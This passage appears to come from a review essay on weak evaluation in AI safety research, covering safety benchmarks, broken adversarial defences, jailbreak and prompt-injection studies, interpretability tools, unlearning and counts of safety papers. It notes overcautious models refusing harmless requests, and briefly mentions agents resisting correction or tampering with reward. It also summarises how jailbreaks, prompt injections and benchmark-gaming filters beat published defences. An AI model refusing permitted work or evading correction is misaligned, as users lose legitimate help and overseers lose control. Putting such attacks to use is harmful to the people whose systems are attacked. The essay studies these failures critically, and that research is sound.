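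The result depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Ren and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't change markedly with base models, which is true of the highest correlations, but their appendix shows large differences elsewhere. The correlation for CrowS-Pairs goes from 28.5% with chat models to −31.6% with base models, and the one for ambiguous BBQ questions goes from −37.3% to 30.8%. Chance alone could explain some of this. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because the models are not independent, and eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

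### Tests on newer models

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) encountered the sampling problem. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act by using tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels them safe or unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model labelled safe had an 85% correlation with its general knowledge across the first nine models, but a 16% correlation across 20 models.

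Their results also depended on the metric. R-Judge's official score, called F1, correlated at 76% with general knowledge on those same 20 models. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. It has a further weakness, because if a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

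Some safety scores carry information beyond capability. A model scores well on AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, if it doesn't complete harmful tasks, even if it tries and fails. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a 72% correlation (95% interval 17% to 97%) between this score and safety on a separate jailbreak test. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so some agreement is unsurprising. Wang and colleagues describe all their analyses as exploratory.

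*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a replication, and it is larger than the original. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It grouped benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models in a similar order. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. The findings held for both the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it. This is the best reason to think that the original result was not specific to the models of early 2024.

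Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 15 percentage points on average. In their example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A biased model might say John, but so might one that reasons badly. Poor reasoning doesn't easily explain why the older chat models did worse on ambiguous questions as their capability rose, although the two studies may have used different scoring. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model.

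### Problems particular to safety

Poor construct validity is common outside safety too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in nearly every paper. Only about half the papers discussed validity. Safety benchmarks also need a definition of what counts as safe, which can change with the context, as *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) notes.

As a result, benchmarks with the same safety label may test different things. Desai and colleagues found that those labelled refusal, bias or safety detection often agreed weakly, and sometimes ranked models in opposite orders. Scoring method predicted agreement better than subject did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the grader tended to agree with each other, whatever they were supposed to measure. A concept like bias may have several parts that vary separately, so Desai and colleagues don't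 take weak agreement as proof of bad design. Still, weak agreement means that a method that improves one bias score may not improve another.

A single safety score, such as HELM Safety's average of five benchmarks, can hide these differences. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) argues that researchers should first establish whether a general tendency to decline harmful requests exists and drives the scores. In Desai and colleagues' data, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a paper that reports only refusals of harmful requests can present an overcautious model as progress.

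*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) is the widest review of what safety benchmarks leave out. It classed 170 of the 210 benchmarks it examined (81%) as testing only risks that the designers already knew about, with prompts fixed in advance. Only two looked for failures that nobody had anticipated. This is partly unavoidable with fixed tasks, but it leaves the search for new failures to research that is harder to score, and therefore harder to get past reviewers who want quantitative results.

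Most of the benchmarks (79%) also score safety as pass or fail, without accounting for how often people make a given request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests in a self-harm category and 84.8% in a sexual content category. Using their estimates of how common these requests are, the formula gives about one unrefused self-harm request per 90,000 queries and one unrefused sexual content request per 110. (Their table has a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from the formula.) Weighting by frequency widens the gap between the two categories from sevenfold to about 800-fold.

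Measuring how often a model fails doesn't show how bad each failure is, and one harmful answer about self-harm could matter more than many unwanted sexual answers. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. On the benchmarks that don't, a method can set a new record by preventing many minor failures even if it lets through a few grave ones.

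## Attacks and defences in research on robustness

Fixed prompts are a weak test of safety against attackers, who can look up the prompts and try different ones. Robustness researchers have struggled to defend against such attackers for more than a decade, and they have repeatedly tested each other's published defences. Their field therefore has an unusually long record of flawed work that conference reviewers accepted.

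### The standard problem and its critics

In the field's standard problem, an attacker alters a photograph to fool a classifier. The attacker may change every pixel, but only up to a limit ε, for example 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, so the picture looks the same to a person. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures x, each with correct label y, for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with |δ| ≤ ε

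Here δ is the attacker's change, |δ| is the largest change to any pixel, and f(x + δ) is the label that the classifier gives the altered picture.

These rules gave researchers a single number to improve. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this number had little to do with security. They looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only by making changes nobody would notice, and found no compelling example, even though well over fifty recent papers had followed roughly these rules.

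Many of the papers mentioned a stop sign that an attacker alters slightly to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could just knock the sign over, and that a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, malware writers can change as much of a program as they like, provided it still works. People who illegally stream boxing matches can visibly crop the picture, because their viewers don't mind.

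Gilmer and colleagues criticised only work that claimed to improve security, and did not investigate why researchers had chosen this problem. The fixed limit and the single score made papers easy to compare, so their choice is consistent with the charge that benchmarks draw researchers to tractable problems, but does not prove it.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defended research on the standard problem, in which an attacker can make only tiny changes to an input. They accepted that this problem is highly limited, but argued that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. They also gave reasons to study it that apply even without a real attacker, such as finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing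 the failure, but a deliberate search might find it.

This is a good reason to study tiny changes, but it doesn't justify calling a model secure once it withstands them. The defence may also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny changes but recognises ordinary stop signs less well.

Later work on network security supports their doubts about real attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues as observing that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using the field's usual mathematical methods to evade an intrusion detector. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world attacks and lists recurring problems with them, including that academics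 had carried them out without malice and that it was unclear who else would want to. Attackers rarely publish their methods, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The criticism also applies less to language models, since many people openly try to get round their safeguards and don't need to hide their changes to the input.

### What happened to published defences

A defence may stop the attacks its developers tried and still fail against new ones. Researchers therefore recommend adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an early example from 2017, in which Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they tested.

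Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from papers that ICLR had accepted that year. Seven of the defences disrupted the usual automated search for attacks without removing the errors that the search was meant to find. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set on attacks. The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked pictures. The stronger of the two still labelled 47% of the pictures correctly under attack.

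Testing then appeared to improve. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers tested 13 defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, almost all of which had such an evaluation, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no better than a baseline model.

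The most recent large test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), examined 12 defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. (In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email.) None proved robust. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with the new ones.

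| Study | Defences tested | Failed at least partly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 7 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | 12 |

That makes 42 failures among 44 defences, but we shouldn't conclude that 95% of all defences fail. Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs to illustrate different ideas, and Nasr and colleagues included commercial filters such as Google's Model Armor as well as academic methods. The 2018 figure of seven failures out of nine is still poor, and it is the best guide to conference review because Athalye and colleagues took all the accepted papers of one kind from a single conference.

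A defence that fails these tests may still have some use. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, but acknowledge that filters can stop less sophisticated attacks.

Security conferences also accept defences that don't work. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted one called Sabre. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) identified a bug in the code used to test it, and fixing the bug reduced robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's developers responded with three revised versions, and Carlini broke each of them.

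Adversarial training still works as a defence, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Other defences have mathematical guarantees, but these typically cover only changes to an input that are smaller than a person could notice.

### Why weak tests passed review

Nobody can try every possible change to a picture. Researchers instead run an attack and count the pictures that the model still gets right. The attack may miss changes that would have worked, so

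measured robust accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy

and a weaker attack makes a defence look better. Authors who compete on an ordinary benchmark cannot make its questions easier. The authors of a defence usually choose the attacks themselves, and can make the test too easy without meaning to.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 proposed defences work. All 10 pass a weak test, but so do 54 of the others, so 64 teams have a result to submit and 84% of those results are wrong. Under a strong test, the same 10 pass but only 5 others do, so 15 teams have a result to submit and a third of those results are wrong. A team is about four times as likely to have something to publish if it uses the weak test. As in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of careless laboratories, this can happen without any dishonesty.

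Reviewers have trouble telling whether a defence was tested against an attack properly adapted to it. Tramèr and colleagues found that authors often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Such a paper still has the section on adaptive evaluation that reviewers expect. A reviewer might have to design a better attack to discover that the one in the paper is too weak, and this can be a research project in itself. The necessary tools already existed, and the code for every defence was public or available on request, so reviewers probably lacked time more than access.

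In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for authors and reviewers. They asked authors to give a threat model that states precisely what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because a claim of robustness is impossible to refute without one. They also told authors to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to try as hard as they can to break their own defence. This last demand conflicts with authors' interests, because they would have no paper if they succeeded.

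When researchers moved on to language models, many dropped these standards. Nasr and colleagues report that most researchers now test defences on a fixed collection of known attacks, or run a general-purpose attack with little computing power. They consider this worse than the practice of ten years ago. Standards fell partly because good tests now take more resources. Programs that needed few resources were better than people at finding attacks on image classifiers, but people are still better at attacking language models. On a subset of the defences they tested, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the more than 500 participants in a public contest collectively succeeded in all of them. Few academic teams could organise such a contest before a deadline.

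Automation can still catch some weak evaluations. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) introduced a tool that partly automates adaptive testing. On 24 defences for image classifiers and similar models, it found significantly stronger attacks than the standard tool against 10 of them and did about as well or better against the rest. A conference could require authors to run such a tool, though a defence that passed might still fail against a human attacker.

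### Do conferences favour attacks?

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. If reviewers applied this standard, attack papers would be much easier to publish, and Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that they are. He collected 16 literature reviews on AI security, labelled the papers they cite as attacks or defences, and counted each paper once.

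| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sources, including preprints | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |

The three conferences that matter most to academic safety researchers lean slightly towards defences, with attack-to-defence ratios of 0.82 at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. Computer-vision conferences account for much of the lean towards attacks among AI venues, with a ratio of 4.64 at CVPR. These figures therefore do not support the claim that machine-learning conferences in general prefer attacks. Together with the record of broken defences, they suggest that the general conferences publish plenty of defences, but that these are poorly tested.

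Zhang gives several reasons why attacks are easier to publish. One failure in one model is enough for an attack paper, and every new model provides another target. A defence has to work across many models and attacks without making the system much less useful, and a later paper may show that it fails. An academic can often demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, but a working defence may require changes to hardware or to a company's product. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so published work may make defence look rarer than it is.

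The count cannot test these explanations. It excludes rejected papers, so a high ratio at a security conference could mean that reviewers prefer attacks or that authors submit more of them. Zhang acknowledges that citations show how the reviews represent the field, not all the research in it. Labelling the papers also required judgement, because many contain both an attack and a defence.

The size of the lead depends even more on which topics the 16 reviews happen to cover. Adding up their citations without removing duplicates gives 1.40 attack papers for every defence paper. This ratio falls to 1.10 if we leave out one review of attacks on models whose internals are hidden (172 attack papers and 5 defence papers), and rises to 1.92 if we instead leave out one review of defences with mathematical guarantees (19 and 162). Attack papers outnumber defence papers in both cases.

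Zhang also considers the objection that AI security needs better use of existing defences more than new papers about them. He accepts that this may be true in some areas. Where it is, changing what conferences reward would do little, because the missing work is mostly engineering.

### The dispute over jailbreak papers

Even some researchers who work on attacks think the field publishes too many similar ones. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post for ICLR's blog track, Javier Rando (2025) complained that jailbreaks had become a new ImageNet competition, in which academics compete for slightly higher success rates. In his caricature of a typical paper, researchers take models with a known weakness and exploit it 5% more often by varying a known method. Such a paper is technically new, but its ideas differ very little from those in earlier work.

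Rando observes that researchers testing a model's robustness still use an early automated attack instead of its slightly improved successors. This suggests that the improvements mattered little, although researchers may also keep the old attack to compare results with earlier papers. He contrasts jailbreaks with buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. After the first well-known paper on exploiting buffer overflows, he writes, the influential work introduced defences or fundamentally new kinds of attack, and security researchers did not produce hundreds of papers on minor variations.

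Rando wants jailbreak papers at the main conferences to break a system that its developers claim is robust, reveal a new kind of weakness, or study new kinds of system. In a later version of his post, he reports that colleagues told him authors are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help, and that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge. He largely agrees with the second point, but would rather newcomers worked on more promising problems.

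A related position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Jie Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published by ICML in 2026), argues that the problems themselves have become harder to study. It compares language models with image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the change to the image is within a set limit. For language models, "harmful" text has no such definition, and an attacker can write anything.

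Researchers often rely on a model to grade answers. If a defence filters answers in much the same way as the grader, it can get a nearly perfect score while letting through whatever the grader misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat an experiment. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) describes even testing a safeguard as "exceedingly difficult" when anyone can download the model and retrain it.

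Rando and colleagues propose that authors state whether they are exposing a real danger or trying to understand robustness, and that reviewers judge the paper accordingly. They accept a vague definition of harm for the first purpose if the danger is clear and immediate. For the second, they recommend narrow, well-defined problems like the tiny image changes that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. The two positions are compatible, since Gilmer and colleagues objected to presenting these problems as matters of security. But authors who want their work to sound important have a reason to leave their purpose unclear.

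The best argument for attack papers is that defenders need them. Nasr and colleagues say that without published attacks, people would go on deploying defences that only appear to work. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* adds that developers can use automated jailbreaks to produce training data for filters. Adversarial training, the defence that has held up best, works only when developers keep generating new attacks during training. Nasr and colleagues easily broke defences trained on existing attacks, so a better way of finding attacks is probably more useful to a defender than another list of successful prompts.

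## Interpretability and unlearning methods adopted before they were tested

Researchers can test a published defence by trying to break it, and a successful attack shows that it fails. Interpretability has no such test, because nobody knows the correct explanation of a model's inner workings against which to check a proposed one. Machine unlearning means removing particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, and researchers have yet to agree on what counts as success. New methods are easy to propose in both fields, and several became popular before anyone had checked them properly.

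### Explanation maps that ignored the model

An explanation map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. The simplest kind is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the picture and S is the model's score for a label such as "bird". Each pixel's value in the map shows how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Researchers proposed many refinements, often guided by how convincing the maps looked.

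In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until everything it had learned was gone. A map that explains the model should change as a result. Gradient and GradCAM maps did, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. In a second test, they trained models on shuffled labels. If a map of a medical scan looks the same whether the model was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

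Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that outlines objects in a picture without using any model. People who see a bird outlined in a map may think the outline shows why the model answered "bird". With two other methods, the bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, even though the signs of the map's values had become unrelated to those in the original map. These methods multiply the gradient by the picture, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the model does.

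The test is easy to run, and Guided Backpropagation dates from 2014, so its users could have discovered the problem four years earlier. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results depend on the data. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified version of the test. The 2018 result therefore shows that a plausible map is poor evidence, not that the method is useless. Some developers have since adopted the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps from a new image classifier.

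### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single number in the list rarely matches a concept that people would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that translates this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. In one widely used SAE, about 114 of 131,000 entries are active at a time. A common way to train an SAE is to minimise

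error in rebuilding the original activations + λ × number of active entries

where λ sets how strongly to penalise active entries. The entries are called latents, and researchers hoped that each would stand for one concept, such as mentions of living rooms.

Two papers in 2023 made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) popular, and researchers had proposed at least seven modified designs by the end of 2024. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling SAEs to larger models one of its two main goals. Researchers mostly compared designs by how accurately each one reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active latents. This score is easy to improve, but an SAE with a better score isn't necessarily more useful for understanding a model.

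*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a practical task called probing, in which a simple classifier uses a model's activations to detect some property of the text, such as whether a headline came from the front page. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no datasets and trained probes on either the ordinary activations or the SAE latents that differed most between the two classes. They expected latents to help most when data were scarce or unreliable, because a probe that uses a few meaningful concepts is less able to fit noise.

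To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the researcher's test results. Under normal conditions, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result would be slightly worse than without them. The conclusion was the same when there were few examples or when one class had many more examples than the other. Validation results are unreliable when training data is mislabelled, so for that case they compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one, and again found no benefit.

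SAE probes also performed poorly on unfamiliar text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a French version of the test it scored 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used the whole text instead of only its last token (a word or part of a word). Kantamneni and colleagues found that much of this kind of advantage can come from comparing the probes with a weak baseline.

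| What the probes could use | How often the SAE probe won |
| --- | --- |
| Both used the last token only | 2.2% |
| SAE probe used the whole text, ordinary probe the last token | 19.6% |
| Both could use either | 8.7% |

A team that stopped at the second row would have written a much more encouraging paper. Kantamneni and colleagues nearly made this kind of mistake. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results had misled them several times and the gains disappeared whenever they worked hard on the baseline.

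They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing under normal conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in a 2025 forum post. They wanted to detect harmful requests even when users disguised them with jailbreaks. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, adding harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous-sounding text.

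An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe using one SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority and speculated that the field had "somewhat over invested" in it.

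The two studies are not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both studies relied mainly on the same language model and the same family of SAEs. However, Rajamanoharan and Nanda had helped to develop SAEs, so they had little reason to want them to fail.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) borrows the idea behind the 2018 checks. It compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network kept its random starting values. On probes using five latents, the partly random versions did only 3–8% worse. This is more worrying than an SAE losing to a linear probe, because it suggests that some of an SAE's apparent success doesn't depend on the concepts it has learned.

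### What SAEs may still be good for

Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need labelled examples of something researchers already know to look for, so it might reveal a problem nobody had thought of. Tests on known concepts can't rule this out. Smith and colleagues found such a problem when one SAE latent responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts in their data were questions. They corrected the data before the main comparison. This helped the ordinary probe too, so the final scores understate what the SAE contributed.

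Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single SAE latent could identify mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. Ordinary probes could also expose the faulty labels, but the latent was considerably more accurate on those sentences. Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for investigating unexplained failures, and see promise in using them to audit models and suggest hypotheses about collections of text. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that a modified SAE probe beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets, although they compared it only with probes that used a single token.

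Others remain optimistic about interpretability as a whole, including Potts (2025), who writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the field's success stories are multiplying fast. These show that a method can work, but people tend to report the tasks where it did, so the stories are a poor guide to how often the method will beat a simpler one.

### Casper's case for benchmarks

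In 2023, before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that interpretability had produced thousands of papers but few tools that engineers used. He blamed poor evaluation, saying that researchers often looked at their results and decided what they meant, or invented a new measure for each paper, which let them pick one that suited their method.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a useless method has a 20% chance of looking better than its rivals on any one measure. If its developers can choose among five independent measures, the chance that at least one will favour it is

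1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

To see how common weak evaluation was, Casper looked at all four NeurIPS 2021 papers with "interpretability" in the title. He thought that none had connected its method to anything of practical value. One claimed that its maps were obviously better than other methods' and supported this by showing examples, three years after Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging by eye. Four papers are too few to describe a field, and one was a theoretical paper that did not set out to offer a tool.

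Casper wanted benchmarks to test whether a method helps with tasks that matter to an engineer, such as predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, changing its behaviour in a controlled way, or replacing it with something simpler. He and his colleagues built one such test by planting 12 hidden triggers, each causing a particular mistake, in image classifiers. They gave people the output of nine interpretability tools and asked them to identify the triggers in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better tools, people chose the right answer less than half the time on average.

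Researchers in image classification had the opposite worry, that everyone was competing on the same few benchmarks, but a poor method there at least got a low score and could be dropped. An interpretability method could stay popular until someone chose to test it. A shared benchmark would have helped, though it could also have narrowed research. The nine tools were the only ones Casper knew of that suited his task, so researchers competing on that task would have had reason to neglect other tools. They might also have become good at finding planted triggers without getting better at finding faults that arise naturally.

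### Unlearning and its early benchmarks

Unlearning researchers had benchmarks almost from the start. A typical benchmark has one set of questions that the model should no longer be able to answer and another that it should still answer correctly. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this structure. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of the papers.

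WMDP is the test of hazardous knowledge on which weaker models look safer. Its developers also introduced an unlearning method, RMU, which seemed to remove that knowledge while preserving harmless knowledge. Accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Thaker and colleagues then found that a single irrelevant term could make the harmless knowledge unusable. They replaced one wrong answer in each ordinary question with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes Covid-19, which is common in the material the model was meant to forget. The right answer was still there, and the original model generally did slightly better than before, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, almost to the level of guessing.

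A method can also score well without forgetting anything. TOFU consists of questions about invented authors, and nearly every question or answer contains the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that refuses to answer whenever a name on the forbidden list appears. It scored at least 99.7% on forgetting and 100% on keeping other knowledge, although the underlying model was unchanged. The developers of another method, ECO, claimed state-of-the-art results using a classifier that separated hazardous questions from harmless ones. The classifier relied on the word "college" in a heading that the testing software added to many of the harmless questions. Without the heading, it was right 37% of the time, worse than chance.

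Newer benchmarks were already more demanding. RWKU, from June 2024, includes adversarial questions and checks whether a model that has forgotten a celebrity still knows about closely related subjects. None of the methods its developers tried did well on both tests at once. MUSE, published a month later, evaluates unlearning in six ways. But Thaker and colleagues say that all the extensions they knew of still tested forgetting and retention separately, and that most papers still claimed success on the original measures. They released question sets that mix the two, and recommend that benchmarks include some questions in unfamiliar formats that developers cannot see.

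### Incentives or trial and error?

Thaker and colleagues mention "community pressure to publish quickly" as a possible reason for overfitting to these tests, but offer no evidence for it. Ordinary trial and error could also explain much of this history. Researchers have to invent a method before anyone can test it, and they may need years to learn how to test it well. A commenter on the forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that early science often has no visible use, and that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before people understood it. But the commenter also thought that too many junior researchers were working on interpretability.

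SAEs fit this innocent explanation fairly well. Companies that publish much of their interpretability research outside conferences were among the most eager adopters, so conference rewards can't be the whole cause. The first negative results appeared in 2024, about a year after the method took off, and people who had worked on SAEs ran some of the most thorough tests. Kantamneni and colleagues also published their tests at ICML, although the Google DeepMind team thought its own results were not a good fit for a paper.

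The failure to test explanation maps is harder to excuse, because the test took little work and required no new ideas. Running it on a popular method in 2014 would probably have taught researchers more than proposing another variation, but a variation was more obviously publishable. Unlearning provides the clearest sign of careless use. WMDP's developers warned that relying on their benchmark alone could give a false sense of safety, but Thaker and colleagues found four papers that had evaluated unlearning only on WMDP.

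## Which safety problems academics take up and which they leave

Explanation maps, sparse autoencoders and unlearning attracted many researchers. Critics also say that academics neglect important problems. This claim is harder to check because neglected problems produce few papers. The usual approach is to count papers by topic and compare the counts with what experts think the field needs.

### Counting safety papers

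Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, selected from 2,666 search results and 117 papers found through citations. They excluded papers that applied to only one narrow use of AI, among others, and sorted the rest into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in a classifier's training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent resisting correction or tampering with its own reward. The group sizes partly reflect the search terms, since a search for "robust" will find a lot of work on noisy data.

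*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) expanded the collection to 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025, mostly by adding work from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. The most common type of risk was now system misspecification, which includes poor modelling choices and flawed benchmarks. This may be because the field changed or because the new sources differ from the old ones.

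A second collection, of 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences, covered problems that were almost absent from the safety collection, such as software that manages workers and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions. Researchers in another field may therefore be studying a problem that safety researchers seem to neglect.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research on new technologies, uses a much broader definition of safety. According to its report *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 safety articles in English between 2018 and 2023. Output grew by 312% but still made up only about 2% of all AI research. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, listed data poisoning, fairness, explainability, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs among the notable topics.

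Critics say that academics write too many papers that rely on benchmark gains to show their value, and too few whose main contribution is to reframe a problem. ETO's totals can't be used to test this claim, because both kinds of paper are less likely to qualify as safety research under the rules in ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, except for NeurIPS 2026, which has not yet taken place. It found 2,328 safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

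Six of the 17 subjects account for 89% of these papers. Interpretability has 657, alignment training 457, adversarial robustness 298, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) 286, safeguards 199 and scalable oversight 164. Only nine papers are about control, which means keeping a system safe even if it tries to evade oversight, and five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it.

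The smallest numbers are the least reliable. The language model read only titles and abstracts and gave each paper one subject, so it may have filed some work on control under monitoring or safeguards. The count covers main-conference papers, so it may leave out the separate NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, where many safety tests would appear. It also excludes rejected papers, so we can't tell whether the count for control is only nine because few people wrote about it or because reviewers turned down their papers.

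### What experts think the field needs

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, many of them authors of representative papers in each area, and 53 responded. About half were academics. Respondents rated only areas they knew, on two scales from 1 to 5:

- Importance was agreement that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
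- Tractability was agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues scored each area by multiplying its average ratings for importance and tractability. Predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second, followed by testing for deception and related behaviour, then monitoring language-model agents. Topics in the mathematical theory of deep learning, such as why very large networks generalise well, ranked near the bottom.

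The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had chosen 3 instead of 5, the area would have dropped to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas because too few people had rated them. The survey was anonymous, so they could not check whether respondents favoured their own specialties. The broader preference for testing and monitoring over theory is more believable because it appears across many areas.

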